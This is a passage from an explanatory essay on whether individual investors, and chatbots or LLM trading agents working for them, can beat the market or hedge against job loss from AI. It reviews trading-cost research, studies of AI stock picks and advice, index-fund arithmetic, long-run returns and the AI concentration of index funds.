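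Another common explanation, a preference for lottery-like bets with a small chance of a very large gain, fits the American data less well. People who wanted a lottery ticket would choose cheap options that expire soon and pay only after a big price movement. Individuals instead bought mainly options with strike prices close to the current share price, and were as likely to choose long-dated ones as short-dated ones. Indian trading looks much more like a lottery, with three-quarters of turnover in index options coming within a day of expiry, though SEBI's records can't show the traders' motives.

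An early win may also encourage people to keep trading. A Californian high-school student made $200 on his first trade, in January 2025, after paying $148 for Nvidia options, then lost $600 to $800 in July (Fortune, 2026). The New Indian Express' *Options trading dominating market, retail losses still high* (2026) reports that, among Indian traders who had both winning and losing quarters, nearly 79% gained less in an average winning quarter than they lost in an average losing one.

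Fund companies also sell products that suit these tastes. *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (2026) examines funds that multiply the daily movement of a share or an index. Companies launch the single-share versions on volatile shares that have recently risen. Individuals account for an especially high proportion of the trading in these funds.

Such a fund doubles a small hedge's gain or loss each day, but not necessarily its final gain. If a share falls 20% one day and rises 25% the next, it is back where it started, but the fund falls 40% and then rises 50%, which leaves it down 10%. AI shares move a lot, so this loss could be large for someone who holds the fund for years in case of displacement.

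Event contracts, which a worker could in theory use to insure against rising unemployment, have a less extreme record. More than half of the accounts on the exchange Polymarket lost money on the US midterm elections in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. Many of those who lost probably thought they understood the subject.

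### Recent gains on shares

*The Value of Information* (2026) describes mixed American evidence on whether individuals choose shares well. Ron Kaniel, Gideon Saar and Sheridan Titman found in 2008 that shares tended to beat the market in the month after individuals bought them heavily. But the shares that users of the broker Robinhood bought most intensely each day then lagged the market by an average of 4.7% over 20 trading days.

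Barber, Lin and Odean, in *Resolving a Paradox*, explain how both can be true. Studies that find good results usually count every share equally, whereas individuals put much of their money into a few widely discussed shares. Suppose they buy nine little-discussed shares for $100 each, which beat the market by 2%, and put $9,100 into a widely discussed one that trails it by 3%. Their average share beats the market by 1.5%, but they end up with $255 less than if the whole $10,000 had earned the market's return. Barber and colleagues tested a strategy of buying the shares individuals favoured most and betting against those they favoured least. It lost 14.8% a year among shares that individuals traded heavily and gained 6.6% among the rest.

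The newest objection is that individuals have also done well with famous shares. Associated Press' *Individual investors' impact on Wall Street grows* (2026) reports an analysis finding that American individuals' purchases in 2025 beat popular funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100. Barchart's *AI Stocks Help Retail Investors Outperform Wall Street Benchmarks* reports that a JPMorgan team found individuals also chose well in 2026, and that most of what they bought was shares in chip makers and other AI companies.

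These gains on shares are real, but they don't show that people can expect to beat the market by trading. They are estimated from what individuals bought as a group, so they don't show what each person earned, and they leave out options, on which many individuals lose money. Sherwood News' *Retail traders' favorite stocks best the market for third straight year* concedes that no authoritative measure of individuals' returns exists, even though Robinhood, which owns Sherwood News, profits when people trade.

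The gains also came largely from one bet, on AI, during years when that bet made money. AI shares are riskier than the market, so part of the extra return may be a reward for that risk rather than an abnormal return, meaning a return above what the risk would justify. AI shares have been falling since July. Morningstar's *Corporations Are Winning the Stock Market* describes a broader comparison, published by David McLean, Jeffrey Pontiff and Christopher Reilly in November 2025, in which individuals had the worst trading record of any type of investor.

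Some small investors may owe their recent success to holding shares rather than trading them. *Does social media information affect individual investor disposition effect?* (2026) describes Ivo Welch's study of Robinhood users, who increased their holdings after both large price rises and large price falls and earned good returns. Welch attributed the returns partly to good timing and partly to steadfastness. Keeping shares through a crash is closer to long-term investing than to trading, and it doesn't require outperforming other investors.

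## Algorithmic advantage, and whether AI tools give it to individuals

Nearly all the profit that India's proprietary firms made from derivatives went to firms that used algorithmic trading, in which software decides on or places the orders. Such firms react faster than individuals and process information more cheaply, and some also profit from filling individuals' orders. A chatbot may help an individual process information, but it can't make an order arrive sooner or change which firm fills it.

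### Speed

Suppose a market maker is offering 400 shares in a British company at £10.00, and the price of the same share on another exchange jumps to £10.005. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while other firms send orders to accept it. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival pays £4,000 for shares it can sell elsewhere for £4,002, and the market maker loses £2. Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping, and it requires a fast connection but no opinion about the company.

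Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. They obtained every message about 350 large companies' shares over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed orders that ordinary market data leave out. Without those orders, a race looks like an ordinary trade. The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, for an average prize of about £2. But races made up about 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them. Worldwide, the prizes come to roughly $5 billion a year.

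Individuals pay for the races without taking part, because market makers recover their losses by charging a wider spread. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost to everyone else's trades at about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. Ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. These figures come from large British companies in 2015, and the cost may be higher for small companies or options. Computers have made trading much cheaper overall since the 1990s, so even with this cost, individuals are probably better off than when people handled trades on an exchange floor.

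### Who fills a small order

American brokers send most of their individual customers' orders to wholesalers such as Citadel Securities, which fill the orders themselves instead of passing them to an exchange. Suppose that on the exchanges a buyer would pay $50.04 a share and a seller would receive $50.00. A customer orders 100 shares, and the wholesaler sells them at $50.03, so the customer pays $1 less than on an exchange. Defenders of the system cite this saving, which they call price improvement. The wholesaler then buys 100 shares from another customer at $50.01, earns $2 on the two trades, and pays the brokers perhaps 20 cents of it for sending the orders.

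Wholesalers can afford to improve prices because individuals' orders are fairly safe to fill. A hedge fund that wants to buy may know that the price is about to rise, while someone buying 100 shares on a phone rarely does. Critics reply that the saving is partly an illusion, because when wholesalers take the safe orders, market makers on the exchanges face mostly well-informed traders and quote wider spreads to protect themselves. If every order went to an exchange, the best prices might be $50.01 and $50.03, and the customer would pay $50.03 without any improvement from a wholesaler. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe prices in that alternative market. Britain and the European Union have banned the payments to brokers, while the United States still allows them.

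Trading costs can depend more on the choice of broker than on the payments brokers receive. Barber, Odean and three other economists placed about 85,000 small orders through several brokers at the same time. Buying and then selling a share cost 0.07% at the cheapest broker and 0.46% at the most expensive, and differences in the payments brokers received did not explain the gap.

### Why cheaper information favours the wealthy

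Analysing a company costs the same whether the investor then buys $1,000 or $1 million of its shares. Suppose the analysis costs $1,000 and reveals that the shares are worth 2% more than their price. After paying for the analysis, the large investor gains $19,000 and the small one loses $980. If AI cuts the cost to $10, the large investor gains $19,990 and the small one gains $10. But cheaper analysis also attracts more large investors, whose buying raises the price. If the shares are then worth only 0.5% more than their price, the large investor still gains $4,990, but the small one loses $5.

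Mihet (2025), in *Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap*, models a stock market in which technology can lower the cost of taking part and the cost of information. Cheaper participation brings in more investors, spreads risk among more people, and narrows the gaps in wealth and returns. Cheaper information widens those gaps by shifting gains towards people who already use a lot of it. Subsidising research tools for everyone could therefore increase inequality.

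The mechanism is easier to see in a simplified calculation, using a rule for demand that is common in models of this kind:

shares held = (V − P) / (r × σ²)

V is what the investor expects a share to be worth in a year, P is its price, r measures dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the share's value. Leaving interest aside, suppose an investor with an r of 0.001 expects a share to be worth $110, with a standard deviation of $20, so σ² is 400. At a price of $100, the investor buys (V − P)/(rσ²) = 25 shares and expects to gain $250. In this setting, allowing for risk halves the value of the expected gain to the investor, to $125.

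An investor with better information is less uncertain. If σ² is 200, the same rule gives 50 shares. As more investors become better informed, they buy more and the price rises, say to $105. The saver now wants only 12.5 shares, and the investment is worth about $31. If fees and effort cost the saver $50, investing was worthwhile at the old price but no longer is, so the saver leaves the market because others became better informed. Cutting the cost of taking part to $20 would bring the saver back.

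Mainardi, Mihet and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Participation Reversal Puzzle*, use this mechanism to explain why the share of US households owning risky assets rose in the 1990s but fell after the mid-2000s, even though financial technology kept getting cheaper. They combined a Federal Reserve survey of household finances with portfolio records from Addepar, which makes software for wealth managers. Households in the middle of the wealth distribution left the market, while informed investors earned higher returns and held riskier portfolios. Mainardi and colleagues estimate that technological change accounts for 49% of the fall in participation after 2007, and they also attribute the rise since the pandemic to it.

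The 49% comes from a model fitted to data, so it is less certain than the finding about who left. Other causes would account for roughly half of the fall. The 2008 crash is an obvious candidate, since many middle-wealth households lost their jobs and savings at the same time.

### The shares that chatbots recommend

AI could in principle give a worker with $1,000 the analysis that only large investors could afford before. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, tested this by asking several language models for stock recommendations every day, in the words an ordinary household might use, before anyone knew how the shares would perform. The models recommended large, expensive companies whose shares had recently risen. Neither the portfolios the models actively managed nor those left alone earned statistically significant abnormal returns relative to shares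 of similar size, valuation and recent performance.

ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots chase headlines when picking stocks research finds* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT that recommended about 20 holdings and kept 18% to 20% of the money in Nvidia. The recommended companies received nearly ten times as much news coverage as the average company. The portfolios beat the S&P 500, but the advantage was unremarkable once the researchers allowed for trading costs and the industries the models favoured. When Nvidia fell 7.8% on 4 December 2026, a portfolio with 19% in Nvidia would have lost about 1.5% from that holding alone, as much as the whole index lost that day.

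A worker who asks a chatbot which shares to buy may therefore end up with a large bet on AI companies without asking for a hedge. That might happen to help a translator, but it adds to a risk an AI engineer already has. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models gave rather similar portfolios to different clients, and that letting models in the GPT-5.4 family search the web made the portfolios more alike. Giving everyone similar advice is reasonable if the advice is to buy a broad fund, but it can't be a good way to hedge risks that differ by occupation.

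### Letting AI models trade

Tests on past data can make AI traders look better than they are in at least two ways. A model may remember what happened, and a careless test may give it news too early. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured both effects. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a mid-size OpenAI model, how particular shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, too low to distinguish from zero. Wang also tested a simple rule: buy a share for a day after good company news and bet against it after bad news. The rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, but many of the headlines had come out after the market closed. When the test used each headline only from the minute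 it was published, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

Wang then ran six small and mid-size models 91 times through a rising US market, a slow fall and a crash, with correctly timed news. None of the runs had a significant abnormal return. In the median run, 78% of the return came from owning shares in general or particular styles of share. Luck also made a large difference. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The models bought shares with the most positive news, but the two that Wang also tested without headlines earned just as much without them.

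Larger models did not do much better in a test on Chinese shares. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, write trading programs using data from 2022 and 2023, and tested them on 2024. Each model was tried at several levels of reasoning effort, and 13 of the 38 combinations made money. Only one beat the market's 17.1% return, by 1.4 percentage points, and the same model trailed the market at its four other effort levels. Astra scored highest overall, mainly because it stayed in cash on about three-quarters of days. It avoided a crash early in the year but missed most of the recovery, and earned 10.7%.

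Live contests avoid the problem of memory, because the models cannot have seen the prices in training. In Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, eight models each received $10,000 in four contests and traded US technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article on ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 had the best result and made 158 trades, while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 such contests and found that the median model made a profit in only two.

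In *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues let AI models trade currencies for six weeks, with mixed results. Qwen and Kimi were among the winners, GPT roughly broke even, and Claude and DeepSeek lost money. As in studies of human traders, the models that traded more did not reliably earn more.

The largest record of individuals trading with AI agents comes from cryptocurrency markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real money, and a later group of 500 to 599 agents that traded from June to August 2026. The later group was unprofitable and did worse than comparable human customers of the same exchange. Many positions that rose by at least 3% within a day still ended in a loss because the agents did not close them while they were ahead. T.J. also replayed 416 real trading situations with leading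 models and could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions.

Some researchers report that AI tools have beaten the market. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), the 20 shares that an AI agent rated most attractive beat an index of about 1,000 large US companies, and the agent was not simply buying recent winners or shares that rise and fall more than the market. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a simulated account that beat funds tracking the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, although it fell sharply along the way. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), in a working paper for Spain's financial regulator, found that models could beat the market when people guided and supervised them closely. Without this help, they relied on outdated or invented information and made basic mistakes about finance.

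These results show that AI can be useful in a carefully built trading system, but they are weaker evidence that a person with a chatbot and a brokerage account can beat the market. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, fixed rules turned the AI's reports into trades and chose mainly shares that had been rising, so it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. The live contests were short and used models that their makers have since replaced. Alpha Arena's second season, which will test models that can search the web and think for longer, had not begun by late November, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

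### A tool that everyone has

Better models may not change the result for individuals, because competing investors can use them too. Suppose a company's accounts show that its $100 shares are worth $105. If one investor notices, they can gain $5 a share. If a million people's chatbots detect this in the same minute, the first few orders push the price to $105, and everyone else pays that. The profit goes to whoever trades first, which is usually a firm with faster connections. *Claude, make me rich*, a column in the Financial Times' Alphaville newsletter, argues instead that a chatbot has no edge because it imitates the average investor, who has none. That reason is weaker, because models do many things better than the average person whose writing they learned from.

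Wang's data on 2026 prices fit this. An hour after a headline appeared, the remaining price movement was not measurably above zero. Someone who reads the news, asks a chatbot about it and then places an order is usually too late to profit.

An edge could still exist where few others look. A mispriced share in a tiny company might offer a total profit of $300, too little to interest a hedge fund. But a worker would need to find one every few days to replace a wage, while competing with others who had the same idea. A firm with private data or a better private model could have a larger edge, and would have good reason to hide it. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to lead data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". AI may therefore be able to beat the market despite the lack of public successes, but that possibility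 gives individuals no reason to expect a share of the profits.

### AI as a cure for mistakes

Households can gain from AI without outperforming other investors if it persuades them to save, spread their money over many shares, and stop paying high fees. An adviser who charges 1% a year reduces a 5% return to 4%, so $50,000 grows to about $110,000 over 20 years. With an automated service that charges 0.25%, it grows to about $126,000. This gain doesn't shrink when other people do the same.

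Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 US adults to write the question they would put to a chatbot about spending and investing. The researchers sent these questions to GPT-5.2, turned the answers into amounts to spend, save and invest, and simulated the lives of people who followed this advice. More than 99% of the simulated people came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and nearly everyone over 30 built a substantial savings buffer. Individual shares, gold and cryptocurrency made up only a few percent of the recommended portfolios. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave similar results.

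This does not necessarily conflict with the concentrated portfolios that Carlin and colleagues found, because the questions were different. AI tools tend to suggest broad funds when people ask what to do with their money, but list famous companies when people ask for shares. Someone who wants to hedge against AI is likely to ask for shares.

In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, the chatbot gave poor advice to people who lost their jobs. It told them to cut their spending too sharply, even if they had savings they could use. A hedge against job loss is useful only if its owner spends it after the loss, so a worker who followed this advice would cut back while leaving the hedge unspent. Simulated people whose questions resembled those written by men, or by people who knew more about finance, ended up with about 5% more wealth at retirement. Part of the gap between men and women came from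 differences in their questions. But when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical questions, the answers still differed, which explained a third of the gap in recommended shareholdings.

The simulation assumes that people do what the chatbot tells them. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, tested this on 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pensions. Each divided an imaginary pension among 11 products, saw one of two AI recommendations, and could then change the division. They received a cash bonus based on the portfolio's simulated performance. One recommendation was aggressive, with 30% in a single very risky product, and the other was cautious. About 81% of participants changed their portfolios, typically moving about halfway towards the recommendation. Overall, the difference between the two groups'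 final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. If one chatbot recommended 80% in shares and another 40%, a similar response would leave their users' allocations to shares about 15 percentage points apart.

The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on the return they could expect for that risk. Participants also overrated their own choices. About 27% believed their original portfolio offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI's, and only 3% were right. The recommendations came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o in spring 2024. Newer models might give better ones, but people would probably still follow them only partway.

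Chatbots can also reinforce mistaken beliefs. The ftav column describes a study from Goethe University in Frankfurt, which found that investors were significantly more likely to buy shares after researching them with a language model than with a search engine. The researchers attribute this to people's ability to get a chatbot to confirm what they already want to believe. A worker convinced that AI shares are a good hedge against job loss can easily get a chatbot to agree.

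### Robo-advisers

Robo-advisers are older and simpler than chatbots. They ask customers about their age, finances and tolerance for risk, then choose a mix of funds, and many manage the account automatically. They offer better evidence of what automation does for people with little money, because researchers can see what customers did.

In July 2015 the American robo-adviser Wealthfront cut its minimum deposit from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2022), in *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management*, used its records to compare who joined before and after. The number of customers from the second and third fifths of the US wealth distribution rose by 110%, but neither richer households nor the poorest fifth responded. The portfolios Wealthfront would have given prospective customers had an expected return 2 percentage points higher than the ones those customers managed themselves,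 and much less risk from individual companies. In the researchers' model, the lower minimum was worth about 2% of lifetime consumption to households in the second and third fifths, and 65% of that gain came from better diversification.

Reher and Sokolinski contrast their result with Mihet's earlier prediction that financial technology would increase inequality. The later version of Mihet's model removes most of the conflict, because a lower minimum deposit reduces the cost of taking part. This helps only households with money to invest, which limits the benefit for the poorest fifth.

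Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, studied French employees' savings plans, in which a robo-adviser suggests a mix of funds and workers decide whether to accept it. Among users, annual returns rose by about 6 percentage points for those who had been earning almost nothing on their savings and by about 1 point for those who had been earning the most. After the service was introduced, the gap in returns between rich and poor investors was 37% smaller. But the service also opened a gap of about half a point between men and women, who had previously earned about the same. Women were less likely to subscribe, and the service recommended fewer shares to them because their answers suggested less tolerance for risk.

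Part of the gain came from holding more shares between 2017 and mid-2021, when shares mostly did well, so it might have been smaller or negative in a long slump. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose records the study uses. By November 2018, employers had offered the service to about 647,000 workers, but only about 14,600, or roughly 2%, had subscribed.

### What the fast firms can take from someone who rarely trades

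Speed and order handling cost money each time someone trades, so they barely affect a person who buys shares and keeps them. The table applies the figures above to $10,000 of shares, using the London cost of speed for all markets. The spread already includes the speed cost, so adding the rows together would double-count it.

| Source of the cost | One purchase and one sale, years apart | A purchase and a sale every trading day for a year |
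|---|---|---|
| Speed | $1 | $265 |
| Order handling, cheapest broker | $7 | $1,750 |
| Order handling, dearest broker | $46 | $11,500 |

Even at the most expensive broker, someone who keeps the shares for 20 years loses about 0.02% a year. Someone who trades daily would lose more than the whole $10,000 within a year, even without choosing any bad shares. Savers can avoid both costs almost entirely by buying a fund directly from the company that runs it, because the price is then based on the value of the fund's holdings at the end of the day.

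Better-informed traders profit mainly from people who buy overpriced shares and sell underpriced ones. An index fund does not try to judge which shares are mispriced, and trades mostly when savers add or withdraw money or when the index changes. Other traders know about many index changes in advance and can buy the new shares first, so fund investors lose a little to them.

Trading less does not protect a saver from the effect that Mainardi and colleagues describe. If informed investors bid up share prices in general, everyone who buys afterwards can expect a lower return, including the buyer of an index fund. People who already owned shares gained from the rise, but a young worker who starts saving now because of AI has to pay the higher price.

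## What buying and holding an index fund pays

People who keep an index fund earn the market's return minus a small fee, however well the fast firms do. The economist William Sharpe proved this in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991). His proof uses only addition and division, so the case for index funds does not depend on unrealistic theories about markets.

Suppose all the shares in a market are worth $100 billion and return 7% in a year, or $7 billion. Index funds own $40 billion of them, in the same proportions as the market, so they earn 7%, or $2.8 billion. Everyone else, whom Sharpe calls active investors, owns $60 billion and earns the remaining $4.2 billion, also 7%. If the fastest traders own $10 billion of that $60 billion and earn 15%, the other active investors earn only 5.4%. The index funds still earn 7%, because the fast traders' extra profit came from other active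 investors.

Active investors also pay more. If the market returns 7% a year before costs, index funds charge 0.05% and active investing costs 1%, the average index investor keeps 6.95% and the average active investor 6%. Over 30 years, $10,000 grows to about $75,000 for the index investor and $57,000 for the active investor. White, Ragulin and Haghani (2023), in *Sharpe's Arithmetic and the Risk Matters Hypothesis*, call this perhaps the strongest argument yet made for index funds.

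Pedersen's *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* objects that Sharpe's equality holds only if the set of shares never changes. Companies list, issue new shares and buy back old ones, so index funds have to trade, and active investors can profit at their expense. A fund that bought Anthropic in early December, for example, paid about a third more than buyers in the IPO. If it put 0.2% of its money into the shares, the higher price cost its investors about 0.05% of their holdings, roughly a year's fee at the cheapest funds. Pedersen's objection is correct, but costs this small don't overturn the third premise for people who buy a broad fund and keep it.

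### Long-run returns and the worst decades

US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025 (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*). A dollar invested in US shares in 1900 grew to $3,296 after inflation, compared with $7.50 for long-term government bonds and $1.80 for Treasury bills, which are short-term government debt. Shares were also the best investment in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

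The United States was one of the luckier countries. Ara (2026) reports that Spanish shares beat bonds by only about 2% a year over the same period. Japan's Nikkei index peaked in December 1989 and did not return to that level until February 2024. Shareholders in Russia after 1917 and in China after 1949 lost everything, which is a reason to doubt that courts would enforce ownership through a period of mass displacement.

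Even in the United States, shares can lose money over a decade. Someone who bought the S&P 500 at the end of 1999 and reinvested the dividends had lost about 30% of their purchasing power by the end of 2009. If they had kept the shares for another ten years, they would have had slightly more than twice their original purchasing power. Dimson and colleagues note that shares have lost more than 70% after inflation on several occasions. A portfolio with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds never lost more than half.

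The table shows how the range of results for $10,000 in a fund changes with time. It assumes that the fund has a volatility of 18% and that one year's return has no effect on the next. All amounts are after inflation. Investors would do worse than the bad result only one time in 20.

| Years held | Middle result at 6.6% a year | Bad result at 6.6% a year | Chance of a loss at 6.6% | Chance of a loss at 4% |
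|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,700 | $7,900 | 36% | 41% |
| 10 | $18,900 | $7,400 | 13% | 25% |
| 30 | $68,000 | $13,400 | 3% | 12% |

Holding shares for longer makes a loss less likely, but a bad result after ten years is slightly worse than a bad result after one. The usual advice to hold shares for the long term therefore suits a 25-year-old saving for retirement better than a worker hedging against job loss, who has to sell when the job goes, which could be in three years. If the worker has to sell in a slump, a temporary fall becomes a permanent loss.

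Stock market slumps and job losses also tend to happen at the same time. According to Dimson and colleagues, three of the four largest peacetime falls in share prices had economic causes, and the fourth, in 1973–74, turned into an economic crisis.

Future returns may be lower than the historical average. Paul Marsh, one of the Yearbook's compilers, told Investment Officer that compounding would still work for today's young savers, but more slowly than it did for earlier generations. Investment News NZ reports that the 2025 edition had already found that returns this century were below the long-run average.

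### A few companies produce most of the gains

Stock returns vary enormously between companies. Hendrik Bessembinder's *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) examined 29,754 US stocks from 1926 to 2025. The mean return over a stock's life on the market was more than 30,000%, but the median was -6.9%, so more than half of the stocks lost money.

Bessembinder also calculated net wealth creation, the amount that shareholders gained beyond what Treasury bills would have paid them. The total was $91 trillion, and Morningstar's *Why Most Stocks Aren't Worth Owning* reports that 46 companies produced half of it. Only 41% of US stocks beat Treasury bills. In Bessembinder's study of more than 64,000 stocks worldwide from 1991 to 2020, listed on W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, 55% of US stocks and 57% of non-US stocks did worse than Treasury bills.

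Compounding explains much of this. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50% each year, so that it gains 5% on average. After two years, $100 has become $256, $80, $80 or $25. The average is about $110, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Over decades, a few shares multiply in value hundreds of times, while the typical one loses value.

Someone who picked 20 of the 29,754 stocks at random would have had a 97% chance of missing all 46 top companies. That overstates the difficulty for someone who wants AI shares, because they would choose among a few dozen well-known companies. Recent winners have also been easy to name. Robin Powell points out on an index-fund adviser's website that shareholders gained more in the nine years to 2025 than in the previous 91. Much of the recent gain came from technology giants such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple.

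Buyers of individual shares need to know which companies will do better than their current price implies, and knowing that a company is large and famous doesn't help them work that out. A worker who picks AI companies can be right that AI will take their job and still own the wrong developer or chip maker. A fund that holds every listed company will have a stake in the eventual winners once they list, but its other holdings dilute the gains. If a winner makes up 1% of the fund and its share price rises tenfold, the fund gains 9% from that holding.

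### Technologies that succeeded while shareholders lost

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843 and about 6,000 by 1850. The railways changed the country as much as their promoters had promised. Yet railway shares, which had roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Companies had built competing lines, spent more than they planned and carried fewer passengers than investors expected.

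The internet followed a similar course. The Nasdaq index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not regain its peak until 2015, by which time billions of people were online. The network-equipment maker Cisco is a closer parallel to today's AI suppliers, because it sold the hardware that every internet company needed. Its revenue tripled from $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025, but its share price did not pass its 2000 peak until December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the growth of the internet and of Cisco's sales, but waited 25 years to get their money back, apart from dividends.

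Investors may not have been foolish to pay those prices. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, 2009) describes how a boom and a crash can both be rational.

Uncertainty about a new technology raises the share prices of companies developing it. Suppose a company earns $1 a share and is equally likely to grow 20% a year for ten years or not at all. Its expected profit after ten years is about $3.60 a share. A company certain to grow at the average rate, 10% a year, would earn only $2.59. The uncertain company is worth more because compounding makes the gain from fast growth larger than the loss from no growth.

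While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt few people, so investors ask for little extra return to bear the risk. If it is going to be adopted everywhere, a disappointment would hurt the whole economy, and investors want a higher return for holding the shares. If the return they want rises from 6% to 10% a year, the value today of that $3.60 falls from $2.01 to $1.39, a drop of almost a third, although nobody expects lower profits. Pástor and Veronesi found support for the model in American railways from 1830 to 1861 and in internet companies from 1992 to 2005. They argue that people can recognise such a bubble only afterwards.

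This prediction is awkward for workers, because the widespread adoption that brings down the shares in this model also displaces workers. Chen's model of a sudden jump in AI predicts the opposite, that investors accept a lower return on AI shares. The two models differ over who benefits when the technology succeeds. In Pástor and Veronesi's model, success makes the typical investor richer, so the shares pay most when money is least needed, whereas in Chen's it makes the typical household poorer, so the shares pay when money is badly needed. If AI enriches shareholders in general while displacing a minority of workers, Pástor and Veronesi's model is probably closer to how the market will price AI shares, and the displaced minority will own a hedge that other investors treat as a risk.

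People who buy later in a technology boom can still do well. Railways made up 63% of the US stock market's value in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet Dimson and colleagues find that railway shares have beaten the US market since 1900. By 1900 the weakest lines had gone bankrupt and expectations were modest. The price investors paid mattered more than the industry's growth, so people who overpay can lose heavily even when an industry succeeds.

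### What funds earn and what their investors earn

A fund's published return is what someone would have earned by investing once and holding. Real investors add and withdraw money, so their returns also depend on timing. *Mind the Gap 2026* (Ptak, 2026), an annual study for the research firm Morningstar, estimated both returns for US funds over the ten years to the end of 2025.

| Type of fund | Fund's return per year | Average invested dollar's return per year |
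|---|---|---|
| All funds | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| US shares | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Large US companies of all kinds | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Single industries | 10.6% | 9.4% |

Part of the gap between funds' returns and their investors' returns does not come from bad decisions. Suppose a fund returns 20% in one year and 5% in the next, or about 12.2% a year. A saver who puts in $1,000 from wages at the start of each year ends up with $2,310, a return of 10% a year. The saver followed standard advice but earned less than the fund because they had $2,200 invested in the worse year and only $1,000 in the better one. Ptak makes the same point and warns against treating the gap as proof that investors are foolish.

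In May 2026, before Morningstar's latest edition, Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues examined its method in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds' Returns*. They estimated that poor timing costs mutual fund investors only 0.10% a year, not about 1.2%. If they are right, most of the gap Morningstar reports comes from its method and from the pattern of saving.

The gap for each type of fund is more useful to a worker than the headline figure. The category with no gap includes funds that track the S&P 500, which many people buy automatically through a workplace pension. Single-industry funds, which someone hedging against AI might buy, had one of the larger gaps. The gap was larger still, at 1.8 points, for exchange-traded single-industry funds, which are easy to buy and sell on a phone. For someone who buys such a fund, the third premise depends on behaviour as well as arithmetic.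 Morningstar's method may exaggerate these gaps, but probably not enough to reverse the ranking.

### How much of an index fund is AI

Anyone who buys the whole market now makes a large bet on AI without choosing to. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counted 41 AI-related companies in the index in October 2026, which made up 48.7% of its value. Of the earlier booms Bianco compared, only the nineteenth-century railways reached as high a share. If these 41 companies lost half their value and the others stayed level, the index would fall by about 24%.

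The figure depends on which companies are included. Bianco uses a list by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan with 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight electricity and other utilities, and four makers of capital equipment. Bianco counts the full value of each company, although some earn most of their profits from advertising or office software, so the true exposure is probably below 49%. No one can calculate it exactly because a company's share price isn't split between its AI business and its other businesses.

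Buying a global fund only partly reduces the bet on AI. American companies make up about 62% of the value of the world's stock markets, so if roughly half of that is AI-related, a global fund holds about 30% in American AI companies. Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers add to that share. Dimson and colleagues find that the US market was more concentrated in its largest companies at the end of 2025 than at any time in at least 100 years.

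Bianco also found that AI shares and the rest of the index had recently tended to move in slightly opposite directions. If that lasted, the rest of the index would cushion a fall in AI shares, but six months of price data is too little to rely on.

### What the high prices imply

Central banks have been warning about current share prices. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. According to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the Bank still considers share prices too high on some measures, even after their recent fall, and thinks they depend heavily on technology companies earning the profits expected from AI. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) attributes current prices to "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies.

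Borrowing adds to shareholders' risk, because lenders get paid first. The Bank of England estimates that the debts and other commitments of the largest cloud companies exceed $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, though prices partly recovered.

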